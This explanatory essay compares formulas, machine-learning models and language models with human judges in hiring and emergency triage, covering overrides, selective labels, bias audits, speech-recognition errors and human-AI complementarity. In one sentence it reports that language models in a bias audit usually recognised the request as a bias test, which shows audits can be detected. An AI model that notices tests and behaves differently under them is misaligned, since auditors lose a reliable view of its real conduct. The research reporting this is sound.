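Consistency is the correlation between the marks a judge gives and the marks her own average weights would give. The recruiter's average weights are right, so the middle term is 1. If test and interview marks are unrelated and equally spread out, her consistency is 0.86. Her validity is then 0.43, compared with 0.50 for a formula. If she looked only at the test on Monday and only at the interview on Thursday, her consistency would fall to 0.71 and her validity to 0.35.

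Even that extreme version loses less than the judges Kuncel and colleagues studied, whose coefficient was about 64% of the formula's. Real judges probably also get the average weights wrong, for instance by overweighting whatever is most striking about a candidate.

Inconsistency does no harm if the judge departs from her usual weights for good reasons, such as noticing something in an interview that makes one applicant's past jobs unusually relevant. The full lens equation has an extra term for such insight, but earlier research cited by Kuncel and colleagues found it to be zero or close to zero in most studies. As a result, a formula fitted to a judge's own past ratings tends to predict better than the judge. Software trained on recruiters' choices could therefore predict better than those recruiters just by being more consistent, though it would also repeat any mistake they made regularly.

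### Managers who overrode a job test

A formula can only use the facts that someone has entered. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Managers who override a machine score often believe they have similar knowledge about an applicant, and the practical problem is whether they can tell it from a hunch.

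Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had adopted an online job test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the rating and could still hire whomever they liked. Because the firms introduced the test at different places at different times, the economists could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

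They then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant ahead of an available green one. To account for some managers having more chances to do this than others, they divided each count by the maximum possible with the same applicants. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers mostly overrode the test because they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired before them.

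Length of stay matters in these jobs because people leave quickly and training replacements is expensive, but it is a poor measure of how good someone is at the work. A manager might accept a shorter stay in exchange for a better worker. Where the economists had data on output, they found no sign of this trade-off.

Nobody assigned exceptions at random, though, so a badly run site might both push managers into odd hires and drive people away. In records of applications and hires, an applicant rated green who has taken another job can also look like one the manager rejected. I find the result persuasive about managers' overrides on average, in jobs where a firm hires many people for the same work. It doesn't show which individual overrides were right, and some surely were.

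### Nurses and a model predicting hospital admission

Emergency departments can test predictions much sooner, because they learn within hours whether a patient is admitted. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to predict, at the end of triage, whether each adult they saw in September and October 2024 would be admitted. The 574 nurses recorded "yes" or "no" for 46,912 visits.

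The researchers had trained a model on the same hospitals' records from 2019 to 2023. One part used age, vital signs, past diagnoses and earlier visits, and the other used the text of the triage note. The model averaged the two parts' outputs to estimate the probability of admission, and the main comparison counted any estimate above 30% as a "yes".

| | Triage nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
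| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% |

About 194 of every 1,000 visits ended in admission. By these rates, the nurses correctly predicted 126 of those admissions and the model 138. The nurses also predicted admission for 115 patients who were not admitted, compared with 89 for the model. The model made fewer errors of both kinds, so the gap cannot be due to the nurses predicting admission too readily or too rarely. A rule that predicted no admissions at all would have been 80.6% accurate.

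Nover and colleagues also tried combining the two, with the nurse's answer as an extra vote. The combination was right 86.2% of the time and the model alone 86.7%. This is a weak test of whether the nurses knew anything the model didn't. It used a stricter threshold of 50%, at which the model found only 45% of admissions, and it recorded the nurses' answers only as "yes" or "no", so a nurse who was certain counted the same as one who was guessing. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better than it when they felt confident.

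The model had much of the information the nurses had. Its inputs included the nurse's own notes and the urgency level she had just assigned, which was one of its three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history. To that extent, the study compared a nurse's quick prediction with a formula applied to her own observations, much as the hiring research did. But the model also used years of coded diagnoses that a busy nurse may not have had time to read, so some of its advantage may come from having more information.

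Predicting admission also differs from judging urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home that evening, while a frail patient with an infection may safely wait an hour for a bed she will certainly need. In the hospitals' records, about 35% of patients at the most urgent of the five triage levels were not admitted. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (2026) makes the same distinction about the American triage scale, which its designers meant for deciding who needs care first.

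The hospitals wanted the predictions for planning beds, where a false "yes" could leave a bed empty while another patient lies in a corridor. Raising the threshold to 70% makes 88% of the model's "yes" answers correct, but the model then finds only 21% of admissions. The study didn't put the predictions to use, but Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* reports that the team planned to try the model in live work next and measure waiting times.

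### Did an AI beat doctors at emergency triage?

In spring 2026, news outlets reported a result that sounded much closer to triage. A typical example is *Fortune*'s *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026). *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the research behind these reports, appeared in *Science* on 30 April. The paper reports six experiments, five of which used written cases or published puzzles. The baseline of "hundreds of physicians" in its summary comes mainly from those five, while the emergency comparison had only two physicians.

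*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom the hospital later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final version includes 76 such patients. For each patient, the researchers took the record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission.

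Two specialists in internal medicine and two language models from OpenAI, o1 and GPT-4o, received the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. At the triage stage, the text covered the patient's age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival and first vital signs, along with the nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and urgency rating.

Two other internists on the research team read each full record, including later visits, and settled on the true diagnosis. They then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A program had put all the lists into one format, and when asked to guess whether a person or a machine had written a list, the scorers nearly always said they couldn't tell. The results count the lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

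| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage desk | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model named the diagnosis for 51 patients, while the two doctors named it for 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time before they discussed their disagreements, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement.

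In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected to the headlines because the study tested internists and no emergency doctors. She noted that the internists came closest to the model at admission, the stage they deal with in their own work. Their familiarity with that stage may explain the smaller gap, but the gap may also have narrowed because everyone had more information by then. NPR, the American public radio network, corrected its headline.

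Her more serious objection is to the task itself. An emergency doctor who can list five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain will list conditions that could kill, even if heartburn is more likely. That list scores badly if the patient has heartburn, although the doctor has done her job. Panthagani would rather count how often the model misses a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar in another experiment, which tested an earlier version of o1 on 18 teaching cases. The model's typical list included 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the doctors' lists did. They acknowledge that decisions in an emergency department often depend on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, and they call their emergency experiment a proof of concept.

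Panthagani also noted that the emergency team had questioned and examined the patients, so at triage the model already had the nurse's urgency rating, which is what triage is meant to produce. The experiment therefore tested whether a machine can offer a useful second opinion on a nurse's notes. By that standard the result is impressive, and current models would probably do at least as well, since o1 dates from December 2024.

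Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that an average of 67% doesn't show which patients the model gets wrong. He asked whether the errors fall mostly on older people, those who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so the experiment also could not show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone well enough to go home, as most people who come to an emergency department are.

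A language model also lacks the consistency that gives a formula its advantage over a judge. A weighted sum treats the same facts the same way every time, but ChatGPT Health gave different advice in borderline cases when a relative played down the symptoms, although the patient's condition had not changed. So the decades of research favouring formulas don't automatically apply to chatbots. Emergency services that want a consistent score can still get one from a model built for a single question, such as the Copenhagen system that estimates from a call whether the patient's heart has stopped.

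## What machine scores miss or distort

A consistent score can still mislead. An employer has job performance records only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels, so a screening model can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it rejects.

### Applicants whom nobody hired

In an invented example, an accountancy firm has hired 100 of 1,000 applicants for bookkeeping jobs over several years. It fits a model to the records of those 100, and the model has a single rule, which predicts that applicants with a bookkeeping certificate will do well and those without one will do badly. The table shows how the 100 did, and also how all 1,000 would have done, which the firm can't know.

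| | Hired, did well | Hired, did badly | All applicants who would do well | All applicants who would do badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 76 | 19 | 400 | 400 |
| No certificate | 2 | 3 | 120 | 80 |

The firm finds the rule right in 79 cases out of 100 (76 + 3) among the people it hired. Among all the applicants, the rule would be right in 480 cases out of 1,000 (400 + 80), slightly worse than tossing a coin.

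The figures differ partly because the recruiters also read references, which the model doesn't use, and picked the better certified applicants. Of the certified people they hired, 80% did well, compared with 50% of certified applicants in general. The firm also hired only five people without a certificate. Even though 60% of uncertified applicants would do well, two or fewer out of five would do well by chance about 32% of the time.

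Once the firm follows the rule, it stops hiring people without certificates, so it gets no more records that could prove the rule wrong. The woman who kept her family's shop accounts for nine years could easily be one of the 120 good applicants the firm keeps missing.

Emergency services have a milder version of the problem, because people usually ring again when a patient gets worse. *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a pilot study, examines 80 Finnish emergency calls for words that callers use when someone's heart has stopped. It included calls in which the dispatcher suspected a cardiac arrest or the crew found one that the dispatcher had missed. The dispatchers missed only two arrests, a sensitivity of 96.2%, compared with 73.9% in a review of studies from around the world. The sample could not include an arrest that the dispatcher missed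 and no crew reached. It also left out ordinary calls, so a program trained on these 80 would have no examples of callers using the same words about a patient who had only fainted, unless the dispatcher had suspected an arrest.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a remedy for selective labels. They add points for applicants who are unlike the people in the firm's records:

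score = predicted quality + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus

uncertainty bonus = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of facts about the applicant, written as numbers, and x̄ is the average list. V is a grid that adds up how far past cases differed from that average on each fact and each pair of facts. The bonus is large for someone who differs from the average on facts that hardly vary in the records. Statisticians use the multiplier 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be.

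With a single yes-or-no fact, such as the bookkeeping certificate, V is the number of records times the share with a certificate times the share without, or 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75. An uncertified applicant is 0.95 from the average and gets a bonus of 0.95 ÷ √4.75, about 0.44, while a certified applicant is 0.05 from the average and gets about 0.02. The table also shows what happens if the firm hires 20 uncertified people and adds them to its records.

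| | Predicted quality | 1.96 × bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, at the start | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Uncertified, at the start | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Certified, after the 20 hires | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Uncertified, if 12 of the 20 do well | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Uncertified, if 8 of the 20 do well | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The score is used only to rank people, so it can exceed 1. It includes a bonus for applicants the firm knows little about, which puts uncertified applicants at the top at first. As records on them accumulate, the bonus shrinks, and whether the firm keeps hiring them depends on how they perform.

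Li and colleagues tried this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 10% of their interviews led to a hire. The researchers fitted an ordinary model and a model with the bonus to the interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had each model pick as many of the later applicants as the recruiters had interviewed. They counted an applicant as good if the firm would hire that person after an interview.

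| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees the firm hired or would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviewees who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models outperformed the recruiters, but the ordinary model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Adding the bonus raised that share and slightly reduced accuracy. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the model also raised the share.

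The 32% and 27% are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants the recruiters rejected would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. The inference fails if recruiters had weeded out weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so if that had happened, strict recruiters should have ended up with better interviewees than lenient ones, but they didn't.

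The test also replayed old records, so the models could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed too. The researchers measured quality by whether the firm hired the candidate, and they had performance ratings for only a small group. I expect a live trial to show a smaller gain, but the gap between 10% and 27% is wide enough that I'd still expect some gain.

A control room cannot withhold a critical-care team to see what happens to the patient. But with little extra work, it could have clinicians view a few calls that a program had ranked low and record what they found.

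### Scores that predict something else

A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Employers have far more records of recruiters' decisions than of employees' work, so software companies often train their models on the decisions. Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts: predicting whether a recruiter would grant an interview, and counting everyone who never had an interview as a failed hire. The second shortcut assumes every rejection was correct.

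Researchers used one firm's records to build two models, one that imitated recruiters' interview choices and one that predicted hiring. The imitation model ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time, while the hiring model ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. A buyer who compared those two figures might choose the imitation model. Yet among people who had interviews, its scores had almost no relation to whom the firm hired, and the slight relation was negative. When each model picked the top half of the interviewees, the firm had hired about 7% of those picked only by the imitation model and 17% of those picked only by the hiring model.

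Applying the recruiters' usual weights consistently did not make the imitation work at this firm, because those weights were evidently wrong. Being hired is also only a proxy for doing good work, though a closer one. Zhao and Wei caution that better predictions on a company's private records are evidence of how well a model does the task in those records, but do not prove that the company hires better people.

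In emergency departments, admission is a tempting substitute for urgency because every hospital records it. A model trained to predict admission would underrate patients who need immediate help but soon go home. Its scores would also reflect reasons for admission that have little to do with danger, such as having nobody at home.

The level of ambulance crew that dispatchers sent is another convenient record. *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers* describes a study by Meischke and colleagues in King County, Washington, in which dispatchers sent different levels of crew to calls with a language barrier than to other calls with about equally serious complaints. A program trained to predict dispatchers' choices would use the caller's English as a sign of what the patient needs.

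### Treatment that hides a correct warning

Some scores predict an event that staff then try to prevent. Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 50 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. A program flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Nurses treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40.

The hospital's records now show 10 flagged patients who deteriorated and 10 unflagged ones. The program's positive predictive value appears to be 10% (10 of 100 flagged patients), although it was really 40%. Its sensitivity appears to be 50% (10 of 20 patients who deteriorated), although it was really 80%. Both measures appear lower as the nurses prevent more deterioration. If the hospital retrains the program on these records without recording the treatment, the new version will give lower scores to patients with the signs that prompted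 the nurses to act.

Programs that detect something already present largely escape this problem. A patient's heart has stopped, or hasn't, before the ambulance leaves.

Among employees, the distortion often goes in the opposite direction. A manager who sees that a new bookkeeper scored 92 may give her the best trainer and the easiest clients, and her good results will then seem to confirm the score. An employer can guard against this by hiding the score from whoever trains and rates her. Avery and colleagues' experiment on recorded interviews had a similar safeguard, since the employers who later hired those applicants presumably never saw the AI's scores.

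### Names on résumés and triage notes

Amazon's résumé model is the best-known case of software that treated groups differently. Li and colleagues recount that it marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in captain of a women's crew team, and that Amazon scrapped it. They also mention an audit of another screening model, which found that the two things that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Removing the gender field does little when so many other words indicate gender. Both models are older than the language models employers use now.

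Researchers test language models for hiring bias by giving them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each, matched to real entry-level job postings in the United States, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. In other researchers' field experiment on 108 large American firms, the gap among human employers was 1.6 points. The 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of them also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

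These gaps are too small for anyone to notice in an ordinary day's work. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It passed only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A recruiter can't make this comparison, because a real applicant has no matched counterpart with a different name.

Gao and colleagues present their result as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. Two Meta models, both released in 2024, differed as much as some generations did. The small one favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and the large one showed no clear gap. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses.

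Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, extended the method to emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models about job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the rate of "yes" decisions differed by about 0.2 percentage points between Black and white applicants, with a confidence interval reaching no further than half a point either way.

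The triage result is weaker. When the models ranked four patients by priority, a penalty of up to 0.23 places could have gone undetected. Each subject had only 12 basic cases, and names reveal little about who someone is.

Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 of a place. This effect was at least as large as any effect of race that the researchers measured on the rankings, though the data are not sufficient to establish that it was larger. A program that ranks applicants in batches could therefore favour whoever uploaded a CV first.

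The models also tended to identify the test. When the candidates differed only in name, 89% of the models' answers to a follow-up question about the request's purpose described it as a check for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran based their rankings on a disguised version in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, and only 2% of the answers mentioned bias.

Software that summarises résumés without scoring them can introduce bias that is harder to notice. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote from résumés differing only in the applicant's name. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise varied with the name, mostly at the extremes. The same bookkeeper might be "competent" under one name and "outstanding" under another. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries,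 the variation helped and hurt applicants about equally. A standard fairness audit based on averages might therefore miss the name's effect on individual applicants.

### Accents and short answers on emergency calls

Software that analyses what an emergency caller says usually transcribes the speech first, a step that written applications don't need, and any transcription errors carry over into the score.

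EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias by accent, disability and race. The fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023 without addressing the warning, and experts have called for it to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. This is evidence of a missing test, but it doesn't show that the system has harmed anyone.

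Studies of speech recognition give good reason to run the test. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which five commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. For Jamaican Patois, one widely used model had an error rate of 89%, and a version retrained on Patois still had 30%. People under acute stress also tend to revert to the speech they grew up with, so the software may do worst on the most frightened callers.

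Address errors can matter as much as medical ones. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 speech models on street names spoken by people in the United States and found an average error rate of 44%, although such systems do well on standard tests. Speech systems can also miss short answers, such as the "uh-uh" a caller is quite likely to give to "Is he breathing?" *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical uses, cites evaluations in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases, usually by dropping or garbling them.

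Galbraith and colleagues propose software that warns the dispatcher when its confidence in a transcript is low. It calculates confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the speech model assigns to each fragment of text. If the result is below 0.7, the software prompts the dispatcher to listen to the audio. The team has not tested the design on real emergency calls.

Averaging can hide an uncertain fragment. If nine fragments have a probability of 0.95 and the one that matters has 0.3, the result is still 0.85 and no warning appears. A word the software drops altogether has no probability, so it can't lower the average. The warning should therefore catch a call that is unintelligible from start to finish, but it could easily miss a single lost "uh-uh".

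The King County study suggests that human call-takers are not a neutral standard either. A fair test would compare the software's errors with theirs on the same calls and for the same groups of callers.

### Applications written with AI

A score can also go wrong because the facts it uses no longer indicate what they used to. In hiring, this has already happened with cover letters. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, and good workers found that effort easier or more worthwhile, which made the letter what economists call a *signal*.

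*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short contracts. Before language models were widely used, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of winning it as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. Once language models were widely used, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

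*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same website around April 2023, when it introduced a button that writes the letter. Across more than 5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Workers who had previously written poorly gained most from the button. Employers gave more weight to workers' past record on the site, and the correlation between that record and replies rose by 22%. This is sensible for employers but hard on newcomers, who may have no record for the same reason that they have no performance data.

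The two papers differ somewhat on how much harm this does. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers there hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the weakest fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied real outcomes over the following months and found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages. The simulation describes an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues may have observed too few months for the effects to appear. Both papers cover short contracts on one website, and their evidence concerns letters more than CVs. For CVs, the main sign of the same problem is that micro1's interviews exposed a gap between the skills applicants listed and those they could show.

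A model trained on applications from before 2023 would still give a high score to a well-tailored letter, and it would still test as accurate on records from the same years. The uncertainty bonus may help here too, because it keeps adding results for people the current formula would reject. In a simulation where applicants' quality changed over time, Li and colleagues found that models with the bonus learned about the change more effectively.

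Emergency callers don't have the same reason as job applicants to polish their accounts. The inputs to emergency scores change for other reasons, such as a revised question script or a new infection that makes an ordinary cough more worrying.

### What a reviewer can see in a single case

Checking one case at a time catches some of these faults but has no chance against others.

| Fault | In a single case | Across many cases |
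|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Invisible, because a rejected applicant has no outcome | Appears if the employer hires some low scorers or compares strict and lenient recruiters |
| Substitute target | Visible only in an obvious clash, such as a low score for a patient struggling to breathe | Appears when someone compares the score with urgency or job performance |
| Outcome changed by treatment | Sometimes visible to the clinician who saw the treatment work | Appears if the records include the treatment |
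| Bias by name | Almost never visible | Appears in thousands of matched pairs |
| Speech errors | Visible to someone who listens to the call | Differences between groups appear in transcripts checked against the audio |
| AI-written letters | Rarely visible with any confidence | Appears as a falling correlation between letters and later work |

A reviewer who can run the program again can find some of its faults. If a recruiter shuffles a batch of CVs and gets a different ranking, that one vacancy is enough to show that the ranking depends on something other than the CVs' contents. Changing a single name is less informative, because even the clearly biased GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer for both names in 94% of pairs.

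The easiest way for buyers to identify a substitute target is to ask what outcome the developers trained the software to predict. An answer of "whom recruiters interviewed" or "who was admitted" shows that the target is a substitute before the software has scored any cases.

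## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

A person and a machine show *complementarity* when together they outperform whichever of them does better alone. Organisations often have a person review a machine's recommendations, assuming that a careful reviewer can only improve them. Experiments find complementarity less often than this assumption implies, and simple arithmetic explains much of why. A reviewer may notice that a candidate's nine years of bookkeeping were classified as "retail" and override the low score, but she will also sometimes override a machine that was right.

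### When an override helps

Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. A reviewer checks all the answers and overrides 80, correcting 30 errors and introducing 50. Together they get 850 + 30 − 50 = 830 right, 20 fewer than the machine alone.

Every override of a yes-or-no answer either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps only when the machine was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, here more than 40 of the 80. Where there are more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this:

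change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (share of overrides that correct an error − share that create one)

For this reviewer, that is 0.08 × (0.375 − 0.625) = −0.02, or 20 cases in 1,000.

She spotted errors better than chance, since her 80 overrides caught 30 errors and 80 cases picked at random would have included about 12. It was still hard for her to improve on the machine because a good machine leaves few errors to find. She overrode 20% of its wrong answers (30 of 150) and about 6% of its right ones (50 of 850). The table applies those two rates to a weaker machine and a stronger one.

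| Machine alone, right out of 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she creates | Team, right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 60 | 41 | 719 |
| 850 | 30 | 50 | 830 |
| 950 | 10 | 56 | 904 |

A reviewer who improves on one version of the software can therefore make the next version worse without changing her habits.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule for when a person and a machine together beat either alone, assuming that any answer they agree on stands. The machine must be wrong in most of the disagreements that end with the person's answer, and the person must be wrong in most of those that end with the machine's. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, the second condition follows from the first, so only the person's overrides need to be checked.

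They checked the rule against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below give the studies' combined counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Overrides that corrected an error | Overrides that created one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
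| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

The clinicians and the machine together beat either alone in the three studies where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the machine. In the other four, the clinicians improved on their first answers but did worse than the machine. The researchers simulated the machine in five of the seven studies, so its errors may not resemble those of a real product.

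*Under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice, seems to fit Campagner and colleagues' counts better than their suggestion that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. In the knee study, the radiologists corrected about two-thirds of the machine's errors but also overturned 20% of its right answers. They kept a wrong diagnosis against the machine's correct advice 238 times, and gave up a right one for a machine error only 21 times. The specialists who judged colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the machine's errors but overturned 5.5% of its right answers, and their team gained.

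### When one kind of error costs more

The 50% rule assumes that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If they aren't, the direction of an override matters. Changing a "no" to a "yes" prevents a missed case when the reviewer is right and adds a false alarm when she is wrong. Changing a "yes" to a "no" prevents a false alarm when she is right and adds a missed case when she is wrong. Let M be the harm from a missed case and F the harm from a false alarm.

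- Changing "no" to "yes" helps if the share of these overrides that are right exceeds F ÷ (M + F).
- Changing "yes" to "no" helps if the share that are right exceeds M ÷ (M + F).

When M and F are equal, both thresholds are one half.

Suppose the same reviewer works on an emergency line, where a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, and all 80 of her overrides change a "no" to a "yes". Her overrides do more good than harm if more than 1 in 11 of them, about 9%, are right. Of the 80, 30 are right, or 37.5%. She prevents 30 missed cases, which would have been as bad as 300 false alarms, and causes 50 false alarms.

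Now suppose she overrules the machine to hire job applicants it rejected. The employer has plenty of applicants and considers a bad hire twice as bad as missing a good one, so she needs to be right two-thirds of the time when she overrules it. Her 30 good hires gain the employer 30 units, but her 50 bad ones lose it 100. She is as good at finding the machine's mistakes here as in the earlier job, where she helped, but here she does more harm than good.

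These cost ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. A capable applicant whom the machine rejected would consider that error much more serious than the employer does. A false alarm on an emergency line also does more harm when it sends out the last free team.

The emergency reviewer would do great harm if she used the same skill to downgrade calls. If she downgraded 80 calls rated urgent and was right about 30, she would prevent 30 false alarms and miss 50 patients, a loss equal to 500 false alarms. To justify downgrading, she would have to be right about 91% of the time. An ambulance service therefore has good reason to let staff upgrade calls freely and to make downgrading harder.

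*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) derives similar thresholds for a program that contradicts people only where they make enough mistakes on their own. The thresholds are lower when people accept the contradiction mainly in cases they would have got wrong, so the program can contradict such people more often without doing harm.

### What the experiments found

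*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main summary of the evidence. It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results from different tasks can be combined.

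On average, a person and a machine together did better than the person alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the machine, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the machine was more accurate, the combination did worse than the machine alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that found both results, using a machine that was right 73% of the time in each task. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine's help. People classifying bird pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

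Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. A second reason, from the override arithmetic, is that a weaker machine leaves more errors to correct. Neither reason guarantees a gain. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, although the judge was more accurate than the scores.

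Tasks that require choosing from a fixed set of options, as screening and triage do, showed losses (−0.27). Tasks that require creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few comparisons to rule out no effect. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance.

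Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

In October 2026 the same team published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. Across 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, the combination did better by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and there the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain. Still, almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis, and the same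 pattern appeared with much newer AI systems.

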